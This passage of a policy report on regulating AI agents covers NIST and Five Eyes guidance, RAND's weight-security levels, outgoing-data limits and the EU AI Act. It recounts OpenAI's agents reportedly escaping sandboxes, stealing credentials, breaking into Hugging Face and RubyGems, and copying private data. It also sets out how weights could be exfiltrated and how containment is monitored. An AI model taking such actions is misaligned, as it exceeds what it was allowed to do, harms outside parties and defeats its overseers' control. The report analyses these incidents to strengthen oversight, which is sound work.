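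The NIST project closest to a usable set of rules adapts SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. Each adaptation, called an overlay, selects and adjusts the controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents, one for groups of agents and one for AI developers. NIST published the concept in August 2025. By 20 October 2026 it had posted an outline only for predictive AI, such as a program that scores loan applications. ("Super intelligence" here simply means AI. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term.)

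### Guidance for training and testing

The Five Eyes agencies address their advice on designing and developing agents mainly to developers, and their advice on deployment and operation mainly to vendors and operators. Only a few recommendations concern training. The agencies recommend that developers train agents in simulated, controlled environments, so that agents learn the effects of their actions without doing real harm. They also recommend adversarial testing to find agents that score well by exploiting loopholes.

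OpenAI could have argued that it met the recommendation on controlled environments, since its agents worked in sandboxes. The agencies set no standard for how well such an environment must contain an agent. Their advice to operators would have been more useful, because a developer that trains an agent also operates it, often for months. The developer could use short-lived credentials, require approval for new network connections and keep logs out of the agent's reach. A regulator could apply these controls to training and testing with little change.

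In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST's part came from a centre called CAISSI, which appears to be CAISI under a new name. The ten practices are voluntary and range from preparation to reporting.

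Several of the recommendations closely match OpenAI's failures. The three bodies recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible and limiting communication between agents to intended channels, which would rule out a message board like the one in Artifactory. Any network access that agents need should pass through a monitored gateway, preferably with a strict list of permitted destinations. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently, and should have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. After an incident, developers should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, which OpenAI did not do well enough before its restart in July.

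Developers should also create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel might have helped OpenAI learn sooner that its agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. But it helps only if the victim can tell whose agents attacked it.

The most useful part of the October document for lawmakers may be its definition of a "control incident". The term covers significant actions by one or more agents that breach the operator's policies, controls or security measures, when neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agents to take them. It applies during development and testing, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's motive, so Google's view that Gemini's break-ins were not misalignment would not settle whether they were control incidents. The document's examples include exploiting a weakness introduced by human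 error. A developer could still dispute whether an action was "significant".

The definition leaves out actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker instructed the agent. Such actions may instead count as ordinary cybersecurity incidents. A reporting law would need to cover both kinds of incident, or a developer could delay its report while it worked out whether injected text caused the action.

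### Turning guidance into rules

A company does not break the law by ignoring this advice. The Five Eyes guidance ends with a disclaimer of liability for anyone's reliance on it. To make such advice enforceable, lawmakers would have to turn it into testable requirements, give inspectors the access to test them, and set a penalty for violating them.

Separate identity would be among the easier controls to turn into a legal requirement, because an inspector could judge compliance as pass or fail. If a law required a separate, short-lived credential for each training or evaluation run, the inspector could pick fifty runs at random, compare their credentials with the access logs, and try to use one run's credential in another.

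Least privilege is harder, because deciding what counts as "the minimum required" takes judgement. A regulator could ask the developer to write down, before each type of run, what access the agents will have and why. The inspector would then look for access that was missing from the list or that no agent ever used. The October practices also contain phrases such as "where possible", which suit voluntary advice but in a binding rule would let a developer excuse almost anything. A binding version could allow exceptions only if a named manager approves each one in writing.

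Inspectors could test human approval and monitoring by staging incidents. They might slip an obviously dangerous request among routine ones to see whether the reviewer rejects it, or have a harmless test agent try a forbidden connection and time the response. They could test OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm in this way.

The inspector would need access to training systems and their logs before release, and enough technical staff to understand them. A developer could be fined for a missing record, but an inspector who finds that agents can leave a sandbox should be able to stop the training run until the developer fixes the sandbox.

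Guidance can also gain force without a new law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that NIST's agent standards may influence procurement requirements and the actions of supervisors, such as those who oversee banks. US federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, so a finished overlay for agents could also affect the agencies' suppliers. This would mostly affect agents in use, because a government department buying an agent normally examines the product and would learn about its training only if the contract required the developer to provide records.

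The main objection to writing controls into law is that they go out of date. The Five Eyes agencies say the field is still evolving, and a developer could meet a fixed list of controls and still fail to contain an agent. Lawmakers could let a standards body update the list and use the law itself to require developers to pass a practical test before starting a high-risk run. In the test, an independent team would try to get an agent out of the training environment.

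## Protecting model weights from theft

An inspector who finds a hole in a sandbox can order the developer to stop its agents, but nobody can give that order to a thief who has copied the model's weights. The thief can run the model on rented chips in another country, with any harness, and the developer cannot switch it off. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also remove the safeguards in the weights and redistribute the altered model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves also face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

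Stealing a model can be far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights needs only the model's design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND puts the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

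### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report introduced the scale that developers and standards writers now use to discuss weight security. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

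| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access only for staff who need it, multifactor login, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; an outside team tries to break in |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Weights in a few central places, caps on access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
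| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on all outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of defence |

At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits its output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. These rules also hinder outsiders who have stolen an employee's login.

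Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights and the key inside a protected part of the hardware, so even someone who controls the host computer cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. In 2024 the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still find gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's main processor for part of the protection.

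Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent network defences can still have its model stolen through a forgotten copy. RAND also says that its lists of measures are a guide, not a complete standard or compliance regime, so a law that required only "SL4" would leave developers and inspectors to argue about what that meant. The law could instead require a test that RAND includes at SL4, in which a team repeatedly tries to get weights out of the company.

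Such tests should include AI agents as possible thieves. An agent with company credentials, like those OpenAI's agents stole in July, is in much the same position as a human insider. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a model might try to copy itself out. They expect defences against states to cover much of that risk, but their draft has no measures specific to it.

### Limits on outgoing data

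Weights are large files, which gives defenders an advantage that they lack when protecting passwords. Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte and the only way out is a channel limited to 1 megabyte a second:

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Over a 10-gigabit link, the same transfer would take about 13 minutes. The limit gives the security team time to notice the transfer and stop it, if somebody is watching. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for slightly more than 11.6 days before responders began stopping the test runs.

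A thief could also finish sooner by sending less data. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight. If the developer stores 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy is a quarter of the size and would take 2.9 days to send. RAND suggests that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities if the model uses only part of its network at a time. Stealing a quarter of the 4-bit copy would take about 17 hours. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

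RAND's example limit for SL4 is much tighter. All connections together may send out no more than 5% of the size of the weights a year. For the 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At that rate, sending out the full file would take 20 years, and sending out the smallest useful copy would take about 15 months. But 1.6 kilobytes is only around 250 words of English, so a popular chatbot could not run within this limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it both ineffective and very disruptive.

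Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping more of the work inside the protected area, for example by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. That would suit internal research better than a public service, which has to send out a great deal of text in which a thief could hide pieces of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing text really came from the model, which is meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported a working prototype of such a check on the systems that serve its customers.

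These measures do not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the higher levels also require guards and device searches. The measures also do not protect the research methods behind a model, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore proposes a separate five-level scale for research methods.

A cap on outgoing data would not have protected Hugging Face either. An attacker can break into another company by sending only a few kilobytes of commands, so a developer could protect its weights well and still let its agents attack outsiders. A network with no outside connection would have prevented both weight theft and attacks on outsiders.

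### What developers have committed to

Developers' public security commitments currently reach roughly SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It also finds that current protection may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

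Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises for itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would likely be necessary for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For its own models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which it hopes will defeat most attackers' attempts to steal weights. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

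Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The worry about competition is reasonable, but the change also shows that a voluntary promise guarantees little.

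RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which is part of that work, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

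Under the draft, model development takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Systems that handle the weights run only code that the developer has tested and signed. They sit inside that network in "weight enclaves", each of which occupies a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data still holds if every other defence fails. AI models run research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. Staff would have to screen all data brought in from outside, so an arrangement like OpenAI's Artifactory, which has a live route to the internet, would break the rules.

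The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data.

### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI take on more definite duties. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Under Commitment 6, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), signatories must protect models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's lifecycle, so that the risk from theft or unauthorised access is acceptable. They must state which attackers their security is meant to stop and then adopt suitable measures. An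 appendix covers the protection of unreleased weights, stronger controls on the interfaces to them, insider threats and checks that the security works.

The final measure lets a developer choose the attacker against whom it will be judged, rather than setting a RAND level. An earlier version may have come close to setting one, since a METR template for company safety frameworks, apparently based on a draft of the Code, called for at least SL3. METR (2025) updated the template after the final Code, and the same passage now refers to "threat actors" instead. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits the developer's choice by saying that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, but that standard is easier to dispute than a fixed level.

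If OpenAI's unreleased research model met the criteria for systemic risk, the Code's security measures would have applied to it before the July breach. They would have required OpenAI to protect the model's weights and plan for insider threats. They would have done less to protect Hugging Face, because Commitment 6 is about people gaining unauthorised access to a model and doesn't address a model breaking into other companies' systems.

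Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether developers comply. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the Code's measures to practices that companies describe. Such a comparison can show which measures a company has not promised to take, but finding a forgotten copy of the weights requires access to the servers.

### Theft and distillation

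As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But weights have leaked. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Attackers have also broken into AI companies for other purposes, and in one case got into Microsoft's email. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable attackers often go undetected for years.

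Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. The copier does not get the original weights and has to pay for training, and the result may fall short of the original. An outsider cannot distil a model without access to its outputs, so an unreleased model is much safer from distillation than from theft. The technique is common and often legitimate, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes. Companies usually object when the copier breaks their terms of use.

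In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many providers and used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

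China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Some details in the advisory look wrong. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, and the error would not disprove the wider charge. Still, lawmakers should be cautious about relying on the advisory's details.

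The security levels offer limited protection against distillation because the copier uses the same channel as paying customers. RAND counts distillation among its 38 forms of attack and recommends watching for suspicious patterns of queries. The three agencies want developers to detect such accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they receive. Altering answers is risky because a developer that misjudged an account would secretly give a legitimate customer worse answers. Requiring developers to share information about blocked accounts would do less harm and would make it harder for copiers to switch providers.

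### The cost of the highest levels

Many people in the industry object that SL4 and SL5 would slow research and cost a great deal. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Safety research could also suffer, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights.

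Training across several sites may be the hardest problem. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect over a network, so large transfers between them would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make such training infeasible. In May 2026, Anthropic said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It has since built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity. In its October update, Anthropic gave no figure but said it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

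Supporters reply that the damage from losing a model is rising too. IFP, an American think tank, argues in its proposal for a national sprint towards SL5 that AI is becoming part of the country's economy, defence and critical infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues add that the most advanced models get more and more of their value from the research they do inside the company. A model with no outside customers needs to send out much less data, so isolating it is less of a burden. RAND thinks better interfaces can ease the conflict over access, because researchers could do most of their work without being able to copy the weights.

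The supporters have the better case for a small number of models, but their case is weaker for everything a developer makes. A law could require SL3 for frontier models in general and reserve SL4 for those that could help create new weapons or automate research. It would bind competitors in the same country equally, which would remove part of Anthropic's reason for refusing to commit alone, though rivals abroad could still move faster. Requiring SL5 would be premature while nobody knows how to achieve it. But data centres take years to build and chips take years to design, so lawmakers could already require developers to plan both in a way that keeps SL5 possible.

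## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act legally binds any company that offers AI models or systems on the EU market, including American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act has no category for AI agents. Nannini and colleagues say lawmakers left it out deliberately, so that they would not have to rewrite the definitions each time engineers changed how they build AI systems.

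### Two routes to an agent

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Several companies can therefore have duties relating to the same agent. If a Spanish firm sells a recruitment agent that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is responsible for the model, the Spanish firm is responsible for the agent, and employers who use the agent have their own duties.

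Article 53 requires model developers to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

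Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission says these can be decisive. Designation could therefore cover a model that becomes a capable agent through heavy computing at run time, which does not count towards the threshold. But designation is slower than a numerical rule, because officials first have to find out what the model can do.

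The Act's rules for AI systems depend mainly on what the system is for. It lists "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Companies that provide systems for these uses must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent usually isn't, even though it may be able to do far more damage to other people's computers.

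None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

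Mayer Brown also describes draft guidance on products with many possible uses. If a company markets a general office agent without ruling out high-risk uses, regulators would treat the agent as high-risk. The company could avoid this simply by writing in its instructions that customers must not use the agent for hiring, even though the agent would be just as able to rank applicants.

Providers of high-risk agents may struggle to comply even with the extra time. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace does not currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is sensible, but the inventory may miss connections that the agent can find and its provider does not know about.

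The Act's rules for high-risk systems are a poor fit for an agent in training, which has no customers and often no settled purpose. The Act's rules for models matter more for training accidents.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development. It must track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

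The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

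Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework describing how it will handle risk. It must always consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model. The developer then defines tiers of capability and says what would make the risk at each tier unacceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

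Evaluators must give the model suitable tools and a good harness so that they do not underestimate its abilities as an agent. The developer must usually involve independent evaluators as well. During development, it runs lighter checks at points it chooses in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain level. Before release, it sends a report on the risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on models. For agents, the Code also suggests special communication protocols, tools for monitoring incidents and ways of identifying models.

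Much of this applies directly to what went wrong at OpenAI. A developer that took the loss-of-control duty seriously would have had to revisit its risk assessment when agents began seeking forbidden internet access. But the AI Office receives the fullest report only when a release is near, so officials might know little about a model during the months its developer spends training it to act.

The developer has to report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template, and that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property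 or the environment. Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

The Code is more specific about timing. An initial report is due within two days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The explicit category for cybersecurity breaches is valuable for regulating agents, because a break-in may be serious without destroying any property.

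### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. If an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* presents the procedural rules, which have been in force since 10 August. They cover how developers must give technical access and how the Commission runs cases that may end in a fine.

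A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also send the Commission an alert about a model by a simple majority vote. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert can lead to information requests, an evaluation, or designation of the model as having systemic risk.

The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

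The Commission began using its formal powers within a month, sending two sets of requests in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the larger set, on copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies. The other set, on safety and security, went only to some developers of the most advanced models. The figure of 30 therefore doesn't show how many companies had to explain how they contain their agents.

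The safety requests covered security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission also wanted to know how developers would stop people or AI from stealing a model. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering.

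By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, says that the panel contributed questions. The companies had to list every escape by their models, say whether each one had affected the EU and explain how they had changed their practices since. Asking for every escape is wise because Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own cases.

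By the end of November 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction on a model or a finding that either company had broken the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who argues that information requests alone cannot enforce the law. The requests are a reasonable start, because the Commission would need the facts to defend a fine in court.

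### Models still in testing

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. The Act's wording gives this reading some support. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development, and the duty to notify can arise before training ends. Weight security would also make little sense if it began only at release, because someone could steal the weights before then.

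Article 2(8), however, excludes from the Act research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

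The Commission's strongest powers also seem to apply only once a model is on the market, since it cannot withdraw a model before then. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". He says there is no agreement yet on how the AI Office may use its powers before a model's release.

Most of these provisions can be reconciled. A developer that releases a model might have to show that it managed the risks throughout development, including the months before release. That works for a model that customers eventually buy, but not for a research model that never leaves the company.

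A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This is narrower than the Commission's public position. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping a laboratory. Scannell calls it a stretch to say that an escaped agent has been "put into service". The Act's preamble gives the Commission's position some support, because it excuses purely internal uses of a model only if they do not affect people's rights, and OpenAI's agents took private data.

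The comparison with a virus is awkward for the Commission, though, because governments inspect laboratories before a virus escapes. If officials have to wait for an escape, they cannot enforce the duties that apply during training, for example by ordering a developer to repair a sandbox that its agents are already probing.

The table applies the two main readings to the breach of Hugging Face.

| Stage | If duties run from pretraining | If duties start with release |
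|---|---|---|
| May and June: agents in training look for ways online | OpenAI must assess and reduce the risk of losing control | OpenAI has no duty for a model it has not released |
| July: agents attack Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI must manage the risks of both models in the test | OpenAI has duties only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold |
| From 20 July: OpenAI knows its agents did it | OpenAI must report the whole incident | OpenAI must report Sol's part, if that part was serious enough |
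| From 2 August: the Commission has its powers | It can ask about both models, evaluate them and require safeguards | It can act on Sol but not on the research model |

Sol gives the Commission some basis to act even on the narrow reading. Few of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, but some of those few copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version without the safeguards that customers get. That objection is weaker if the underlying model was the same, because the duties apply to the model rather than to the filters around it.

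If OpenAI built the research model from the pretraining run of a model it already sold, the Commission could also argue that the two are legally one model. Under the Commission's guidelines, later development by the same company generally belongs to the same model's lifecycle. The argument would depend on technical records that the AI Office can request.

The breach ended before the Commission could impose fines, so a case about OpenAI's conduct since August, including how it now isolates its tests, would be safer than one about its conduct in July. A recall would achieve little, because OpenAI has already shut the research model down. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that companies can always say they have replaced the model. He suggests that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as limits on internet access until the developer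 fixes a problem. These safeguards would be far more useful than a recall for an agent in training.

### The unreported attack on RubyGems

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be, a problem already seen in an earlier incident.

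RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share Ruby packages. On 12 May 2026, a member of its security team announced a major attack involving hundreds of packages. The registry suspended new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Nobody publicly connected the attack with OpenAI for four months.

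Three outside researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents on 11 September. Willison (2026) reviews their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and the code looked like the work of a language model. The packages also fetched files with tricks similar to those of agents that had taken over disused wikis, and OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. Willison finds the similarity in tricks the most convincing evidence.

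Many of the packages used a Ruby documentation site to collect public data from British government websites. One agent had left a comment in its code describing the program as a malicious crawler for documents from Southwark, a London borough. The packages also tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later. It isn't clear whether they succeeded.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so to get online for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The tasks may well have been harmless, but the method caused RubyGems days of work. The researchers say OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and kept quiet, and he considers both explanations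 bad.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed. The AI Office knew of the incident by then and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that OpenAI did not report another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board, and suggests that the company may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly.

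OpenAI would have an arguable defence under the Act's definition, because closing a registry to sign-ups for four days is a disruption but not obviously an irreversible one, and the harm to property is uncertain. On the narrow reading, the Act might not cover agents in training at all. The Code leaves less room for a defence. If the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning of its agents' role. It had confirmed that role by 12 September, so the deadline would have passed on 17 September at the latest.

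The Act also requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents, which should mean looking for them. If OpenAI missed hundreds of suspicious packages carrying its initials, the Commission could ask whether it was keeping track. An explicit duty to search the logs would be clearer. Developers should also have to report escapes that cause little harm, because the next agent to use the same route may cause more. OpenAI's agents went on to Hugging Face two months after RubyGems, and a report in May could have led officials to ask about containment before July.

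### Monitoring, self-regulation and staff

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's institutions are poorly suited to agents. First, they say monitoring is too intermittent for regulators to oversee agents properly or intervene. The AI Office mostly receives a report before release and another after something has gone wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained wide control within hours, so no regulator working from documents could have stepped in. Developers therefore have to monitor agents and intervene themselves, and officials need to be able to test whether that monitoring works.

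They also object that the Act relies heavily on industry to regulate itself. Companies help write the technical standards, and developers have wide discretion in applying the rules. Under the Code, for example, a developer defines its own risk tiers and decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge that judgement, which makes the Code stronger than a voluntary promise. But the dispute would be over whether the company's own limit was adequate, not whether the company had crossed a limit set by law.

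They think dividing enforcement adds delay. The AI Office supervises an agent when the same company provides both the agent and its underlying model, so it would supervise OpenAI's coding agent. National authorities supervise most other agents. A Spanish authority would examine the Spanish recruitment agent, while the AI Office examined the model. If the agent harmed someone, the two regulators might need each other's evidence to establish which company was at fault.

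The objection about resources is perhaps the most serious. Gardhouse and colleagues think governments struggle to provide the technical expertise needed to supervise agents. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. By comparison, METR's investigation took three people six days and covered mainly one week of one incident. The 60 experts on the Scientific Panel will help, but they are advisers with other jobs.

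The Commission says the law is sufficient. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A spokesperson had told reporters in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more political backing, money and expertise.

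The Commission makes a good case about models on the market, where it can demand access, order safeguards and ultimately remove the product, but a less convincing one about models in training. Its page on agents still describes its thinking as "only preliminary", and its official told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing. More staff would not settle whether the Commission can act during training and testing. The EU could settle this by amending the Act to say that Article 55 applies to any model above the threshold from the start of pretraining, even if the developer never sells it, and that the Commission may halt a dangerous training run or test.

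## State laws and evaluators inside AI companies

Three American states have laws that apply to frontier developers before they release a model. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use or deployment", according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The law therefore covers a research model that never leaves the company. Lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely and take effect on 1 January 2027.

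All three laws rely mainly on disclosure and modest fines. A California bill from December 2026, the ASSURE Act, would add state-assigned evaluators inside the companies and a power to stop training.

### The three laws compared

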